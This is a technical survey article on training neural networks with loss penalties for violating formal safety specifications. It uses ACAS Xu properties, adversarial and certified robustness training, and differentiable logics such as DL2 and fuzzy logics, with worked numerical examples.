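# Training neural networks with a penalty for violating safety specifications

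## What a safety specification is and how it becomes a loss term

An optimiser trains a neural network by adjusting its weights step by step to reduce a loss, which measures how far the network's outputs on the training examples are from the desired ones. Because the loss covers only those examples, a network can do well on all of them and still give a dangerous output for some input in between. Engineers often know in advance which outputs would be dangerous in which situations. They can write this knowledge down as a safety specification and add a second term to the loss that grows as the network violates the specification. Most research on this kind of training uses small networks for control and classification, and the standard test case comes from aviation.

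### The specification and its violation

A safety specification consists of an input region D and an output condition S, the set of outputs that the specification permits. A network f meets the specification if

for all x in D, f(x) lies in S.

*Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints* (Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas, 2019) writes the same requirement as a set inclusion, where every output the network produces from D must lie inside S. Other papers, including *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2026), call the input region the precondition and the output condition the postcondition. The input region is often a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each input. The output condition usually consists of inequalities between outputs, joined by "and" and "or".

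Local robustness is a special case of a safety specification. It requires the output to stay the same for all inputs within a small distance ε of a given example. Fazlyab and colleagues obtain it by taking D as a small box around one correctly classified example and S as the set of outputs that rank the example's class highest. In control problems, the input region D usually comes from the physical meaning of the inputs, such as a range of speeds or distances, and may contain no training examples.

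Gradient descent needs a number that changes gradually as the weights change, so it cannot use a yes-or-no answer to whether an output meets the condition. It can use the violation, which is zero when the output meets the condition and grows as the output gets further from meeting it. An input in D with a violation above zero is a counterexample. If the largest violation in D is zero, the specification holds.

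Finding that largest value is the hard part. A verifier is a program that tries to prove a specification for a trained network or to find a counterexample. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proves that verification is NP-complete for networks of ReLU neurons, which pass positive values on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Every known exact method therefore takes exponential time in the worst case. Each neuron is either on or off, so a verifier that tries every combination faces up to 2ⁿ cases for n neurons.

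A sound bound on the worst violation takes less computation than the exact value. Fazlyab and colleagues enclose the true set of outputs in a larger set that is easier to compute. If the larger set fits inside S, the network is safe. If part of it lies outside S, the test is inconclusive, because the network may be unable to produce any output in that part. Likewise, a sound bound of zero on the worst violation proves that the network meets the specification, but if the bound is 5, the true worst violation could be anything from zero to 5.

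### ACAS Xu, the standard test case

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that advises horizontal turns. Its developers first stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concern about the memory available on certified avionics hardware. In an early prototype, an array of 45 neural networks replaces the table and takes less than 3 megabytes, but the networks create a new certification problem. Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, and Katz and colleagues point out that such tests cannot rule out faults at inputs they skip.

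Each network takes five inputs: the distance ρ and angle θ to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading ψ relative to one's own, and the speeds of the two aircraft, v_own and v_int. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory (five possible values) and the time until vertical separation is lost (nine values). Each is small, with 300 ReLU neurons in six hidden layers. The five outputs are scores for the possible advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right.

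Katz and colleagues published ten properties and checked them with their verifier, Reluplex. The properties are easy to misread because the lowest score marks the advised action, whereas most classifiers choose the class with the highest score. MathWorks reverses the order in its MATLAB documentation by multiplying the outputs by −1.

| Property | Situation | Output condition | Reluplex result |
|---|---|---|---|
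| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder | Score for clear of conflict is at most 1500 | Proof for 41 networks, timeout on 4 |
| 2 | Distant, much slower intruder | Clear of conflict never has the maximal score | Proof for 1 network, counterexamples for 35 |
| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching | Clear of conflict is not the advice | Proof for 42 networks |
| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly | Clear of conflict is not the advice | Proof for 42 networks |
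| 5 | Near intruder approaching from the left | Strong right is the advice | Proof for 1 network |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away | Clear of conflict is the advice | Proof for 1 network |
| 7 | Large vertical separation | A strong turn is never the advice | Timeout on 1 network |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after "weak left" | Clear of conflict or weak left is the advice | Counterexample for 1 network |
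| 9 | Nearby intruder after "weak right" | Strong left is the advice | Proof for 1 network |
| 10 | Far-away intruder | Clear of conflict is the advice | Proof for 1 network |

Property 2 shows how such a sentence becomes mathematics. In words: if the intruder is distant and much slower than one's own aircraft, "clear of conflict" must never have the maximal score. Since low scores are good, this means that it must never be the worst-rated action. The property does not require the network to advise "clear of conflict", which would be a much stronger demand. The input limits of Katz and colleagues are

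ρ ≥ 55,947.691 ft, v_own ≥ 1,145 ft/s, v_int ≤ 60 ft/s,

with both angles free. The output condition, with y for a score, joins four inequalities by "or":

y_clear < y_weak left, or y_clear < y_weak right, or y_clear < y_strong left, or y_clear < y_strong right.

The 60 ft/s is an upper limit on the intruder's speed. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues, 2025) gives it correctly at first but later lists it as one of the box's lower limits, which would make the box cover intruders faster than 60 ft/s instead of slower ones.

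The limits give only one end of each interval. If the other ends come from property 7, which covers all angles and speeds up to 1,200 ft/s, then ρ runs from 55,947.691 to 60,760 ft, v_own from 1,145 to 1,200 ft/s, and v_int from 0 to 60 ft/s. This box fills about 1/5,000 of the box for property 7. If 10,000 training points were spread evenly over the larger box, about two would fall in the smaller one, so ordinary training would have almost no data there.

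A counterexample is not always a hazard. Property 2 failed on 35 of the 36 networks to which it applies, but Katz and colleagues report that this was later judged acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. The counterexample to property 8, however, confirmed a discrepancy with the lookup table that simulations had already shown, and they planned to remove that discrepancy by retraining. A penalty built from property 2 would train away behaviour that the engineers accepted, and nothing in the loss would reveal this, so the choice of specification needs its own justification. Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues base theirs more directly on safety. They work out the regions in which each advisory is safe, then use Reluplex to check whether the network ever issues an unsafe one.

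Verifying networks this small has become fast. Reluplex took about two hours and forty minutes per network, on average, to prove property 1 for 41 networks. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), the fastest tools settled many ACAS Xu queries in one to three seconds, though on different hardware and not necessarily for the same property. But a verifier only checks whether a network satisfies a property. Flinkow and colleagues argue that verification is effective only if the trained network already satisfies the property, and that standard training often fails to achieve this.

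### The penalised objective

The specification penalty brings the property into training. With w for the network's weights, the general objective is

minimise over w: (average task loss on the training examples) + λ · (maximum over x in D of the violation of f(x)).

The task loss is the ordinary training loss, such as the prediction error. The penalty weight λ sets how much a violation counts relative to the task loss; at λ = 0 the formula reduces to ordinary training. Flinkow and colleagues instead multiply the task loss by λ and the worst violation by 1 − λ. Dividing their formula by λ gives the one above with a weight of (1 − λ)/λ, so a large λ in their notation means a weak penalty. Adversarial training also takes a maximum, but it maximizes the task loss over inputs within distance ε of each training example.

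The formula does not specify how to measure the violation, how to treat the maximum over D, how to set λ, or which regions to cover.

For a single inequality, the measure can be the amount by which the inequality fails. Property 2 joins four inequalities with "or", so it also needs a rule for combining the four amounts into one number.

The maximum is harder to handle, because training needs it again after every change to the weights and computing it exactly usually takes too much computation. A search for bad inputs can underestimate the maximum by missing a violation, so the penalty can fall to zero on an unsafe network. A sound bound never underestimates the maximum, but a loose one can stay high on a safe network, so that training changes the weights to prevent outputs that never occur.

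Setting the penalty weight λ too low allows violations in exchange for a better fit to the data, while setting it too high hurts performance on the task. Flinkow and colleagues balance the two with GradNorm, an algorithm that adjusts the weights of the loss terms during training.

The choice of regions includes their shape. Property 6 needs two boxes, one for intruders on each side. Flinkow and colleagues also describe a controller for a gliding drone in which the original limits on one input depend on the value of another, and a box with constant limits can't represent such a region exactly. The objective above depends only on the worst point in a region, so a network that fails at one isolated input can receive the same penalty as one that fails across half the region. Marzari and colleagues argue for locating the full set of unsafe inputs, which gives engineers more information than isolated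 counterexamples do and can guide the collection of extra training data. Computing that set exactly is even harder than ordinary verification.

### A network small enough to compute by hand

*ART* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) illustrates its training method with a network of two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs. The network is part of a simplified monitoring system that tracks one object for a self-driving car. The input v is the object's normalised relative speed, positive when the object is approaching, and θ is its angular position. The outputs y1 and y2 are scores for the actions "report" and "ignore". The system chooses the action with the higher score, whereas ACAS Xu chooses the one with the lowest.

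The specification says that the system should not ignore an object in front of the car that is stationary or moving closer. As a region and a condition:

for all v in [0, 5] and θ in [0.5, 2.5], y1 > y2.

The interval for θ is slightly wider than the front view from π/4 to 3π/4. With the starting weights that Lin and colleagues chose, the network computes

q1 = relu(v + 0.5θ), q2 = relu(v − θ),

y1 = q1 − q2, y2 = 0.5·q1 + q2.

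For the input v = 1, θ = 2, the hidden values are q1 = 2 and q2 = 0, because relu replaces the −1 with zero. The outputs are y1 = 2 and y2 = 1, so the system reports the object and the violation is zero. For v = 4, θ = 1, an object that approaches faster, the hidden values are q1 = 4.5 and q2 = 3, which gives y1 = 4.5 − 3 = 1.5 and y2 = 2.25 + 3 = 5.25. The system ignores the object, so this input is a counterexample. If the violation is measured as the plain difference y2 − y1, it is 3.75 at this point, and the worst violation over the whole region is at least 3.75.

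One step of gradient descent shows how the penalty changes the network's weights. This example uses only the violation at (4, 1), without the task loss, with λ = 1 and the hidden layer held fixed. The weight from q2 to y2 starts at 1. Since q2 = 3, raising this weight by a small amount raises the violation by three times that amount, so a step of size 0.01 lowers the weight to 0.97. By the same rule, the other weight into y2 ("ignore") goes down and the two weights into y1 ("report") go up. At (4, 1) the outputs become y1 = 1.7925 and y2 = 4.9575, and the violation falls from 3.75 to 3.165.

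Enough of these steps remove the violation at this point, but another point in the region may still break the condition. The steps may also make the network worse at its task. For example, a network that reports every object, whatever its speed or position, meets this specification but is useless as a filter, and only the task loss penalises it.

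## Training for robustness around individual examples

Most research on worst-case training uses labelled examples instead of a written specification. A small enough change to an example's input should leave its label correct, so a set of 50,000 labelled images provides 50,000 small regions of inputs, each with a known correct output. The approach grew out of work on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so slightly that a person can barely see the change, but which make a network give a wrong answer, often with high confidence.

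Without special training, this kind of robustness can fall quickly as ε grows. *Property-Driven Training*, a chapter of the Vehicle tutorial, reports results for a small network that classifies pictures of clothing. Vehicle, a tool that checks neural networks against written properties, proved local robustness for 413 of 500 images at the smallest of four values of ε. The number fell to 149, then 19, then zero as ε increased.

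### Searching for the worst input near each example

Adversarial training minimises the average, over the training examples, of the worst loss near each one. With x_i for an example, y_i for its label and L for the task loss, the objective is

minimise over w: average over i of [ maximum of L(y_i, f(x′)) over all x′ within distance ε of x_i ].

The distance is usually the largest change to any single input value, so each region is a box with sides of length 2ε. For images, ε = 8/255 means that every colour value can change by up to 8 in either direction on a scale from 0 to 255.

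Computing this maximum exactly takes too long, so the standard substitute is a search called projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry and colleagues made the basis of adversarial training in 2018. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (De Palma, Durand and colleagues, 2024) describes its steps. The search starts at a random point in the region. In each round, it computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and moves every input value by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss. If the new point lies outside the region, the search projects it back to the nearest point inside. After several rounds, training uses the loss at the last point as its estimate of the worst loss.

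The object monitor from the previous section, with its inputs speed v and angle θ, is small enough to work through this search by hand. The example is v = 1, θ = 2 with the label "report", the radius is ε = 0.5, and the step size is 0.3. The search starts at the example itself, where the score for "report" is 1 higher than the score for "ignore". Lower speeds and lower angles both shrink this lead, so the first step goes to (0.7, 1.7). The second step would reach (0.4, 1.4), which is outside the region, so the projection moves it back to (0.5, 1.5). The lead there is 0.625, the smallest anywhere in the region. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is 0.31 at the example and 0.43 at this point, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss at this point.

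The search makes training slower. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) report in *CTBENCH*, a benchmark of robust training methods, that training with an M-step search takes M + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training. A single large step takes less computation but can cause catastrophic overfitting. De Palma and colleagues describe this as a failure in which the network still resists the one-step search used in training, but its accuracy under a multi-step search drops to about zero. The training loss stays low because the one-step search no longer finds the bad inputs.

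### Keeping the label or keeping the output

Adversarial training penalises a wrong label near an example. A regulariser can penalise a change of output instead:

minimise over w: (average task loss) + λ · average over i of [ maximum distance between f(x′) and f(x_i) over all x′ within distance ε of x_i ].

The label appears only in the task loss, so the second term also works on unlabelled examples. Zhang, Yu and colleagues used this form in TRADES, a 2019 method that treats the two outputs as probability distributions and measures the difference between them. Other regularisers limit how fast the output can change with the input, or keep the network close to a linear function around each example. De Palma and colleagues note that networks trained with the one-step search need such a linearity term to withstand stronger attacks.

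Keeping a network's label unchanged around an example is a different requirement from keeping its output nearly unchanged, and training for one may not ensure the other. Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues studied this in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (2022). According to the Vehicle tutorial's summary, they found that standard adversarial training optimises for one particular definition of robustness, whatever property the engineer later wants to verify.

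With two classes, a network can meet one definition of robustness and fail another. Suppose training has reduced the worst cross-entropy loss in a region to 0.5. The probability of the correct class is then at least e^(−0.5), or about 0.61, everywhere in the region, so the label never changes. But if that probability is 0.99 at the example itself, it could fall by 0.38 within the region, violating a requirement that outputs change by at most 0.1. Conversely, a probability that moves from 0.52 to 0.48 meets that requirement, but the label changes. Both requirements would hold if the worst loss were zero, because the correct class would have probability 1 throughout the region, but the worst loss in trained networks stays well above zero. An engineer who plans to verify a property therefore has a reason to train for that same property, and Vehicle generates a loss from the written property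 for this purpose.

### Certified training on the same regions

Since a search can miss the worst input, certified training replaces it with a sound bound. The three quantities always stand in the same order:

loss found by search ≤ true worst loss ≤ loss computed from a sound bound.

Adversarial training minimises the left-hand quantity, and certified training minimises the right-hand one. The most common bound comes from interval bound propagation (IBP), which computes lower and upper limits on each neuron's value, layer by layer.

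Because interval bounds are loose, training on them alone lowers accuracy a lot. Recent methods therefore combine them with a search for inputs with high loss. SABR searches for one such input, then applies interval bounds to a smaller box around it. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the loss from the search and the loss from the interval bound. Neither method minimises a sound bound on the loss over the whole region around the training example, so a verifier has to prove robustness after training.

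Mao and colleagues compared these methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no change within ε alters the class. Accuracy under attack is the share of test images that are correctly classified and for which a strong search finds no such change. Ordinary training reaches 91.3% accuracy on unchanged images.

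| Training method | ε | Accuracy on unchanged images | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD (search) | 2/255 | 88.7% | 72.4% | about 0% |
| IBP (bound) | 2/255 | 67.5% | 56.1% | 56.0% |
| MTL-IBP (both) | 2/255 | 78.8% | 67.7% | 64.4% |
| PGD (search) | 8/255 | 78.7% | 35.9% | about 0% |
| IBP (bound) | 8/255 | 48.5% | 35.5% | 35.3% |
| MTL-IBP (both) | 8/255 | 54.3% | 36.0% | 35.4% |

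The zeros for PGD are based on only ten images. Mao and colleagues gave the verifier 1,000 seconds for each and stopped when it had failed to prove robustness on any of them. The networks may well be robust on many images, as their results under attack suggest, but nobody can prove it in reasonable time. Certified training makes the proof feasible for almost two thirds of the test set at ε = 2/255, though accuracy on unchanged images is about ten points lower than with PGD. Most of these proofs depend on the verifier, since interval bounds alone would certify only 0.6% of the images for the MTL-IBP network.

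These networks are also large by the standards of verification. The benchmark's main architecture has more than ten million parameters, about 800 times as many as an ACAS Xu network, which has roughly 13,000 weights and is the standard test case for written specifications. Training around examples works on photographs at this larger scale, which is a strong point in its favour.

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) argue in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that earlier papers compared methods unfairly, because each tuned its own method to a single compromise between ordinary and certified accuracy. They retuned four methods with an automated search over all the settings and compared the whole range of compromises each can reach. At ε = 2/255, SABR's ordinary accuracy rose from 79.2% in its original paper to 82.0%, and its certified accuracy rose from 62.8% to 64.1%.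 On Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, the best certified accuracy in their comparison with earlier results rose from 27.7% to 30.7% at ε = 1/255.

At ε = 8/255, plain IBP, a 2018 method, reached 35.35% certified accuracy after retuning, close to the previous best of 35.44%. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that performance at larger radii has stalled. About two thirds of the test images have no certificate against perturbations of this size, which most people would struggle to notice.

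Even these figures are probably too high, because researchers in this field commonly tune their settings on the same test images they use to report results. Kaulen and colleagues did the same so that their numbers would be comparable, then repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments with separate images for tuning. The results were worse in nearly every case.

Chance can also cause errors, because each training run depends on a random seed that affects the starting weights and the order of the examples. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small networks on handwritten digits, changing only the seed and stopping each run once it reached 99.4% accuracy. At ε = 0.007, a verifier proved robustness for an average of 54.3% of 100 test images, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points between seeds. On a set of images of frost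 on Mars, the standard deviation reached 11.8 points. Le and Cao compare this spread with the improvements of at most 9.85 points that eleven papers on certified robustness report, and call such results unconvincing.

The ten networks had ordinary training, which weakens the comparison. For networks with certified training, Mao and colleagues measured a standard deviation of at most 0.68 points in certified accuracy over three seeds, and Kaulen and colleagues found at most 0.5. The large spread in Le and Cao's digit networks probably reflects how sharply their robustness drops as ε grows. The average share of proofs falls from 81.6% at ε = 0.006 to 22.3% at ε = 0.008, so a network whose robustness ends at a slightly smaller ε than another's loses most of its score.

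The warning does apply to any experiment that uses an ordinarily trained network as its baseline, since one unlucky seed can make a new method look tens of points better. At ε = 8/255, even the small spread can hide a difference between methods. Over three seeds, Mao and colleagues report 34.99% for IBP (standard deviation 0.28) and 35.23% for MTL-IBP (standard deviation 0.18).

### What a specification penalty changes

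Training around individual examples can miss violations elsewhere, as the object monitor shows. Within distance 0.5 of the example (1, 2), "ignore" never scores higher than "report", so the network is already robust there. But at (4, 1) it ignores an object that is approaching fast. The main cause is the hidden neuron q2 = relu(v − θ), which lowers the score for "report" and raises the score for "ignore" at that point. Gradient descent in adversarial training on (1, 2) would leave every weight attached to q2 unchanged, because q2 is zero throughout the region around that example.

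A larger radius does not solve the problem. Reaching (4, 1) from (1, 2) requires ε = 3, but that region also contains objects with a speed of −2, which the monitor can rightly ignore because they are moving away. The specification sets separate limits for speed and angle, so it covers the dangerous situations without the harmless ones.

A specification penalty applies to a region of inputs defined by a requirement, and the region need not contain any training examples. This matters for rare situations such as the one in property 2 of ACAS Xu, where evenly spread training data would put only a point or two in the region. Adversarial training would protect only the inputs close to those points.

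Robustness carries over to some inputs outside the small regions. Mao and colleagues tested their networks on images with kinds of corruption that were absent from training. Adversarial and certified training helped against blur, noise and pixelation, but did worse than ordinary training when the brightness or contrast changed. A change of brightness shifts every pixel by far more than ε. Engineers who need correct behaviour under such shifts can't rely on training for small regions to provide it.

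Another difference is that adversarial training assigns one label to each region, whereas an output condition permits a set of outputs. Of the ten ACAS Xu properties, only four (5, 6, 9 and 10) prescribe a single advisory. Property 3 rules out "clear of conflict" and leaves four advisories open, and property 1 limits the value of a score. To train for property 3 with labels, an engineer would have to choose one advisory, such as "strong left", for the whole region, and it would be the wrong turn for many of the intruders there. A specification penalty is zero for all four permitted advisories, so the task loss can determine which one the network gives. Cross-entropy never reaches zero, so it keeps pushing the network towards the one label even after the answer is correct.

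Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, state the formal relation between the two kinds of training. They define an objective, which they call safety-domain training, for k regions D_j, each with a label z_j:

minimise over w: average over i of L(y_i, f(x_i)) + λ · average over j of [ maximum of L(z_j, f(x)) over all x in D_j ].

Their Proposition 1 obtains adversarial training from it by three substitutions. Take one region for each training example and let D_i be the set of points within distance ε of x_i. Give the region the label of its example, so that z_i = y_i. Then remove the separate data term at the front. What remains is

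minimise over w: λ · average over i of [ maximum of L(y_i, f(x)) over all x within distance ε of x_i ],

which is the adversarial objective multiplied by λ. For any positive λ, the same weights minimise both.

Keeping the data term gives a mixture of ordinary and adversarial training, which is also common in practice. Mao and colleagues weight the ordinary loss by 1 − r and the robust loss by r. Dividing the objective of Lechner and colleagues by 1 + λ gives the same formula with r = λ/(1 + λ). For several methods at small radii, r = 0.7 worked best, which corresponds to a λ of about 2.3.

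Safety-domain training allows any region but assigns each region a single label. Replacing the loss L(z_j, f(x)) with a measure of violation removes this restriction and gives the specification penalty, averaged over the regions. Adversarial training is therefore a special case of this penalty in which the data determine both the regions and the correct outputs. Both objectives can use the same search methods and bounds, although the regions in a specification are often much larger than those in adversarial training.

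Lechner and colleagues also assume that any example inside a region has that region's label. Regions around examples can similarly conflict with each other. If two examples with different labels lie less than 2ε apart, their regions overlap, and no network can give the points in the overlap both labels. The Vehicle tutorial notes that when points sampled from a region are added to the training data, some get the wrong label if the true boundary between two classes runs through the region.

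The guarantees also differ once the network is in use. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that a robustness certificate gives a distance within which the predicted class can't change, but doesn't show that the class is correct. A classifier that assigns the same class to every input would be certified at every input. On a test set, the predicted class can be checked against the correct label, but a deployed system has no label for a new image. With a box specification, software can check whether the proof covers the current sensor readings by comparing them with the box's limits.

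### Which requirements engineers can write down

The best argument for taking regions from data is that, for some tasks, nobody can write the specification directly. A car's vision system should detect pedestrians, but no formula describes the set of images that contain one. Limits on pixel values can't describe it, because a pedestrian can appear anywhere in the picture, in any clothing and any light. But a correctly labelled photograph of a pedestrian belongs to the set, and so does every image that differs from it by at most a few steps in each pixel's value. For such tasks, regions around examples may be the only ones that anyone can state precisely.

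Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, object that local regions cover the input space only sparsely and give no guarantee for inputs far from known ones. How much this matters depends on the task. For a controller with five inputs, each scaled from 0 to 1, a region with ε = 0.05 fills 1/100,000 of the space, and 10,000 such regions cover at most a tenth of it. The rest consists of situations that could occur. For photographs, the regions cover a far smaller share, but nearly all of the remaining space is random noise that no camera will record.

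The training regions cover the space of photographs so sparsely that a new picture will almost never fall inside one. Two pictures of different pedestrians, for example, differ by far more than 8/255 in many pixels. The robustness therefore has to generalise, just as accuracy does, and certifying each new picture requires a new proof. The certified accuracies of 64% and 35% on CIFAR-10 measure how well the robustness generalises.

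The argument from data is much weaker for controllers, because their inputs have a physical meaning and a few limits were enough for each of the ACAS Xu properties. Many systems contain both kinds of network. One turns camera images into positions and speeds, and the other uses these to select an action. Engineers can train the first around examples and the second against a specification, but the proof for the second assumes that the positions and speeds it receives are correct.

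Some requirements have an exact formula but compare several outputs of the same network, so they don't fit the form of one input region and one output condition. Monotonicity is an example: when one input rises and all the others stay equal, a certain output must not rise. A checker can't recognise a violation from one input alone and has to compare two. Boetius and Leue call such requirements hyperproperties and express several of them, including limits on how fast the output may change and a simple form of fairness. (Their formula for monotonicity omits the condition that the other inputs stay equal. Without it, the output could depend on no other input at all.)

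They turn a hyperproperty into an ordinary specification by building a larger network. It contains one copy of the original network for each input in the comparison, plus two small hand-built networks, one that generates the inputs and one that computes a number that is non-negative exactly when the requirement holds. An existing verifier can then check that this number is never negative over a box. This makes the verification problem larger, since checking monotonicity takes two copies of the original network and checking the fairness requirement takes one for every value of the protected attribute.

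Boetius and Leue rely on the auxiliary networks being exact, so replacing the hand-built image generator with a trained one would not solve the pedestrian problem. A trained generator only approximates the set of pedestrian images. The guarantee would cover whatever the generator produces, including some images without a pedestrian, but would not cover real images that the generator can't produce.

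Researchers have tried a similar approximation for text. A language-processing network first converts a sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that places sentences of similar meaning near one another, and a box in the embedding space can serve as an input region. *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar et al., 2024) examines this approach and calls its main difficulty the embedding gap, which is the imperfect match between the box and the meaning it should represent. A proof for the box may therefore cover points that correspond to no sentence, or to sentences with a different meaning, and may leave out some paraphrases.

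With large language models, the output condition is also missing, because nobody has inequalities that separate harmful answers from harmless ones. Instead, people usually use a learned classifier to judge answers. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), for example, Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic trained classifiers on synthetic text generated from plain-language rules about permitted and forbidden content. A classifier's score can replace the violation in a loss, and it can capture distinctions that no one knows how to write as a formula.

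A score of zero then means only that the classifier detected no harm. Training that lowers the score may produce harmless answers or harmful ones that the classifier misses, and the loss is the same in both cases. A proof would have to cover the language model and the classifier together, and would still show only that the score is low. Counterexamples also become uncertain. Anyone can confirm that an ACAS Xu network breaks property 2 by comparing its five outputs, but a high classifier score may come from a harmful answer or a classifier error, and a person has to decide which.

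## Measuring how far an output is from the permitted set

When an output condition consists of inequalities, a formula can compute the violation directly from the network's outputs. The formula is useful in training only if it also has a gradient that shows which outputs to raise and which to lower.

### From one inequality to a distance

Take the condition a ≤ b, where a is an output and b is another output or a fixed limit. The standard measure of its violation is the hinge:

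max(0, a − b).

The hinge max(0, a − b) is zero while a ≤ b and grows by 1 for each unit by which a exceeds b. When a exceeds b, the gradient is 1 with respect to a and −1 with respect to b, so a step of gradient descent pushes a down and b up. When the condition holds, the gradient is zero and the penalty leaves the weights unchanged. A single hinge is enough for Property 1 of ACAS Xu, which limits the score for "clear of conflict" to 1500. A score of 1520 gives a violation of 20.

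Lin and colleagues use a more general measure in ART, the distance from the output to the nearest permitted output. Their object monitor gave the scores 1.5 for "report" and 5.25 for "ignore" when an object approached fast. The permitted set begins where the two scores are equal, and the nearest such point is (3.375, 3.375), about 2.65 away in a straight line. The hinge gives 3.75, the difference between the two scores. For this inequality, the two measures differ by a constant factor of √2, which a change in λ can cancel out.

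The distance can also be defined for conditions with several inequalities. If "or" joins them, the output only has to reach the nearest of several permitted sets, so the violation is the minimum of the separate violations. If "and" joins them, ART takes the maximum, which can underestimate the true distance. For example, if both coordinates of an output must be at most zero, the point (3, 4) is 5 away from the permitted set, but its larger violation is 4. The maximum is still zero exactly when all the inequalities hold.

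### The rules of DL2 and of fuzzy logics

A differentiable logic has a rule for every way of building a formula, so a program can turn a written condition into a loss automatically. Fischer, Balunović and colleagues (2019), in *DL2*, proposed one of the first designed for neural networks. Its main rules are

loss(a ≤ b) = max(0, a − b),

loss(A and B) = loss(A) + loss(B),

loss(A or B) = loss(A) × loss(B).

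Adding losses for "and" and multiplying them for "or" works because no loss is negative. The sum of two losses is zero only if both are zero, while their product is zero if either one is. The first version of the 2025 framework paper by Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues swaps the two operators. With a product for "and", a single satisfied inequality would make the total loss zero, even if all the others were violated.

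DL2 has no formula for "not", so it rewrites the condition until "not" applies only to single comparisons, which it then reverses. Property 2, for example, requires that "clear of conflict" does not have the maximal score. Its score is maximal if it is at least as high as the score for weak left, and the score for weak right, and so on. Negation turns each "and" into "or" and each "at least as high as" into "lower than", which gives the four inequalities from the first section.

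Fischer and colleagues found that when a sum combines terms on very different scales, such as the distance between two images and a network score, gradient methods tend to reduce only one of them. They therefore take simple limits on the inputs out of the formula and enforce those limits by projection.

Fuzzy logics, which are much older than deep learning, give every statement a degree of truth between 0 (false) and 1 (true). The loss is 1 minus the truth of the whole condition. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2024), in *Comparing differentiable logics for learning with logical constraints*, use this rule for comparisons:

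truth(a ≤ b) = 1 − max(0, a − b) / (|a| + |b|).

It measures relative error, so 21 ≤ 20 and 21,000 ≤ 20,000 are equally false. The hinge gives 1 and 1,000.

| Rules | Values of A and B | A and B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ART | Violation, 0 is best | max(A, B) | min(A, B) |
| DL2 | Violation, 0 is best | A + B | A × B |
| Gödel logic | Truth, 1 is best | min(A, B) | max(A, B) |
| Product logic | Truth, 1 is best | A × B | A + B − A × B |
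| Łukasiewicz logic | Truth, 1 is best | max(0, A + B − 1) | min(1, A + B) |

### Property 2 with invented scores

Suppose an ACAS Xu network gives these scores for a distant, slow intruder: clear of conflict 10, weak left 9.5, weak right 8, strong right 7 and strong left 6. This output violates property 2, which requires at least one other score to be higher than the score for clear of conflict. The other four scores fall short by 0.5, 2, 3 and 4, and only one of them has to exceed it to satisfy the property.

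ART's rule takes the minimum, which is 0.5. The gradient is 1 with respect to the clear-of-conflict score, −1 with respect to the weak-left score, and zero with respect to the other three scores.

DL2 multiplies the four numbers and gets 12. The gradient for each alternative is minus the product of the other three numbers: −24 for weak left, −6 for weak right, −4 for strong right and −3 for strong left. The gradient for clear of conflict is 37. A training step therefore raises all four alternatives, with the largest increase for weak left.

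For the fuzzy logics, the four inequalities have truth values of about 0.97, 0.89, 0.82 and 0.75.

| Rules | Loss | Scores that receive a gradient |
|---|---|---|
| ART | 0.5 | Clear of conflict, weak left |
| DL2 | 12 | All five |
| Gödel logic | 0.026 | Clear of conflict, weak left |
| Product logic | 0.00013 | All five, each less than 0.0004 in size |
| Łukasiewicz logic | 0 | None |

Łukasiewicz logic fails here because the truth values of four slightly false statements add up to more than 1, which makes the condition count as fully true under the rule for "or". The loss on a counterexample is then zero, so training on it changes nothing.

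A minimum or maximum passes the gradient to only one term. If the task loss keeps the score for weak left low, ART's rule passes no gradient to the other alternatives until one of them becomes the nearest. The same happens with "and". Property 5 requires strong right to have a lower score than each of the other four advisories. The maximum corrects only the worst of these four comparisons, while DL2's sum corrects every one that fails.

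A product has a different weakness, because one small factor shrinks the gradients of all the others. If weak left rises to 9.99, its inequality fails by only 0.01 and the loss falls to 0.24. The gradient for weak left is still −24, but the gradient for weak right has shrunk from −6 to −0.12. If all four inequalities fail by 0.1, the loss is 0.0001 and each gradient is −0.001. That output is ten times further from the permitted set than the previous one, so DL2's loss ranks the two in the wrong order.

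Strict inequalities cause trouble at the boundary. A tie for the maximal score breaks property 2, but the hinge is already zero there. DL2 treats a < b as "a ≤ b and a ≠ b" and adds a constant ξ when the two values are equal. This makes the loss positive at a tie but gives gradient descent no slope to follow. A margin m solves the problem:

max(0, y_clear + m − y_weak left).

With m = 0.5, training continues until "clear of conflict" scores at least 0.5 below "weak left". As a result, some outputs that already meet the condition still have a positive loss.

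### Soundness, completeness and shadow-lifting

*Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* (Capucci, Atkey and colleagues, 2026) defines two requirements for a loss that penalizes violations of a condition. The loss is sound if a low value guarantees that the condition holds, and complete if the value is low whenever the condition holds. Fischer and colleagues prove that DL2's loss is zero exactly when the condition holds, so DL2 is both sound and complete if "low" means zero.

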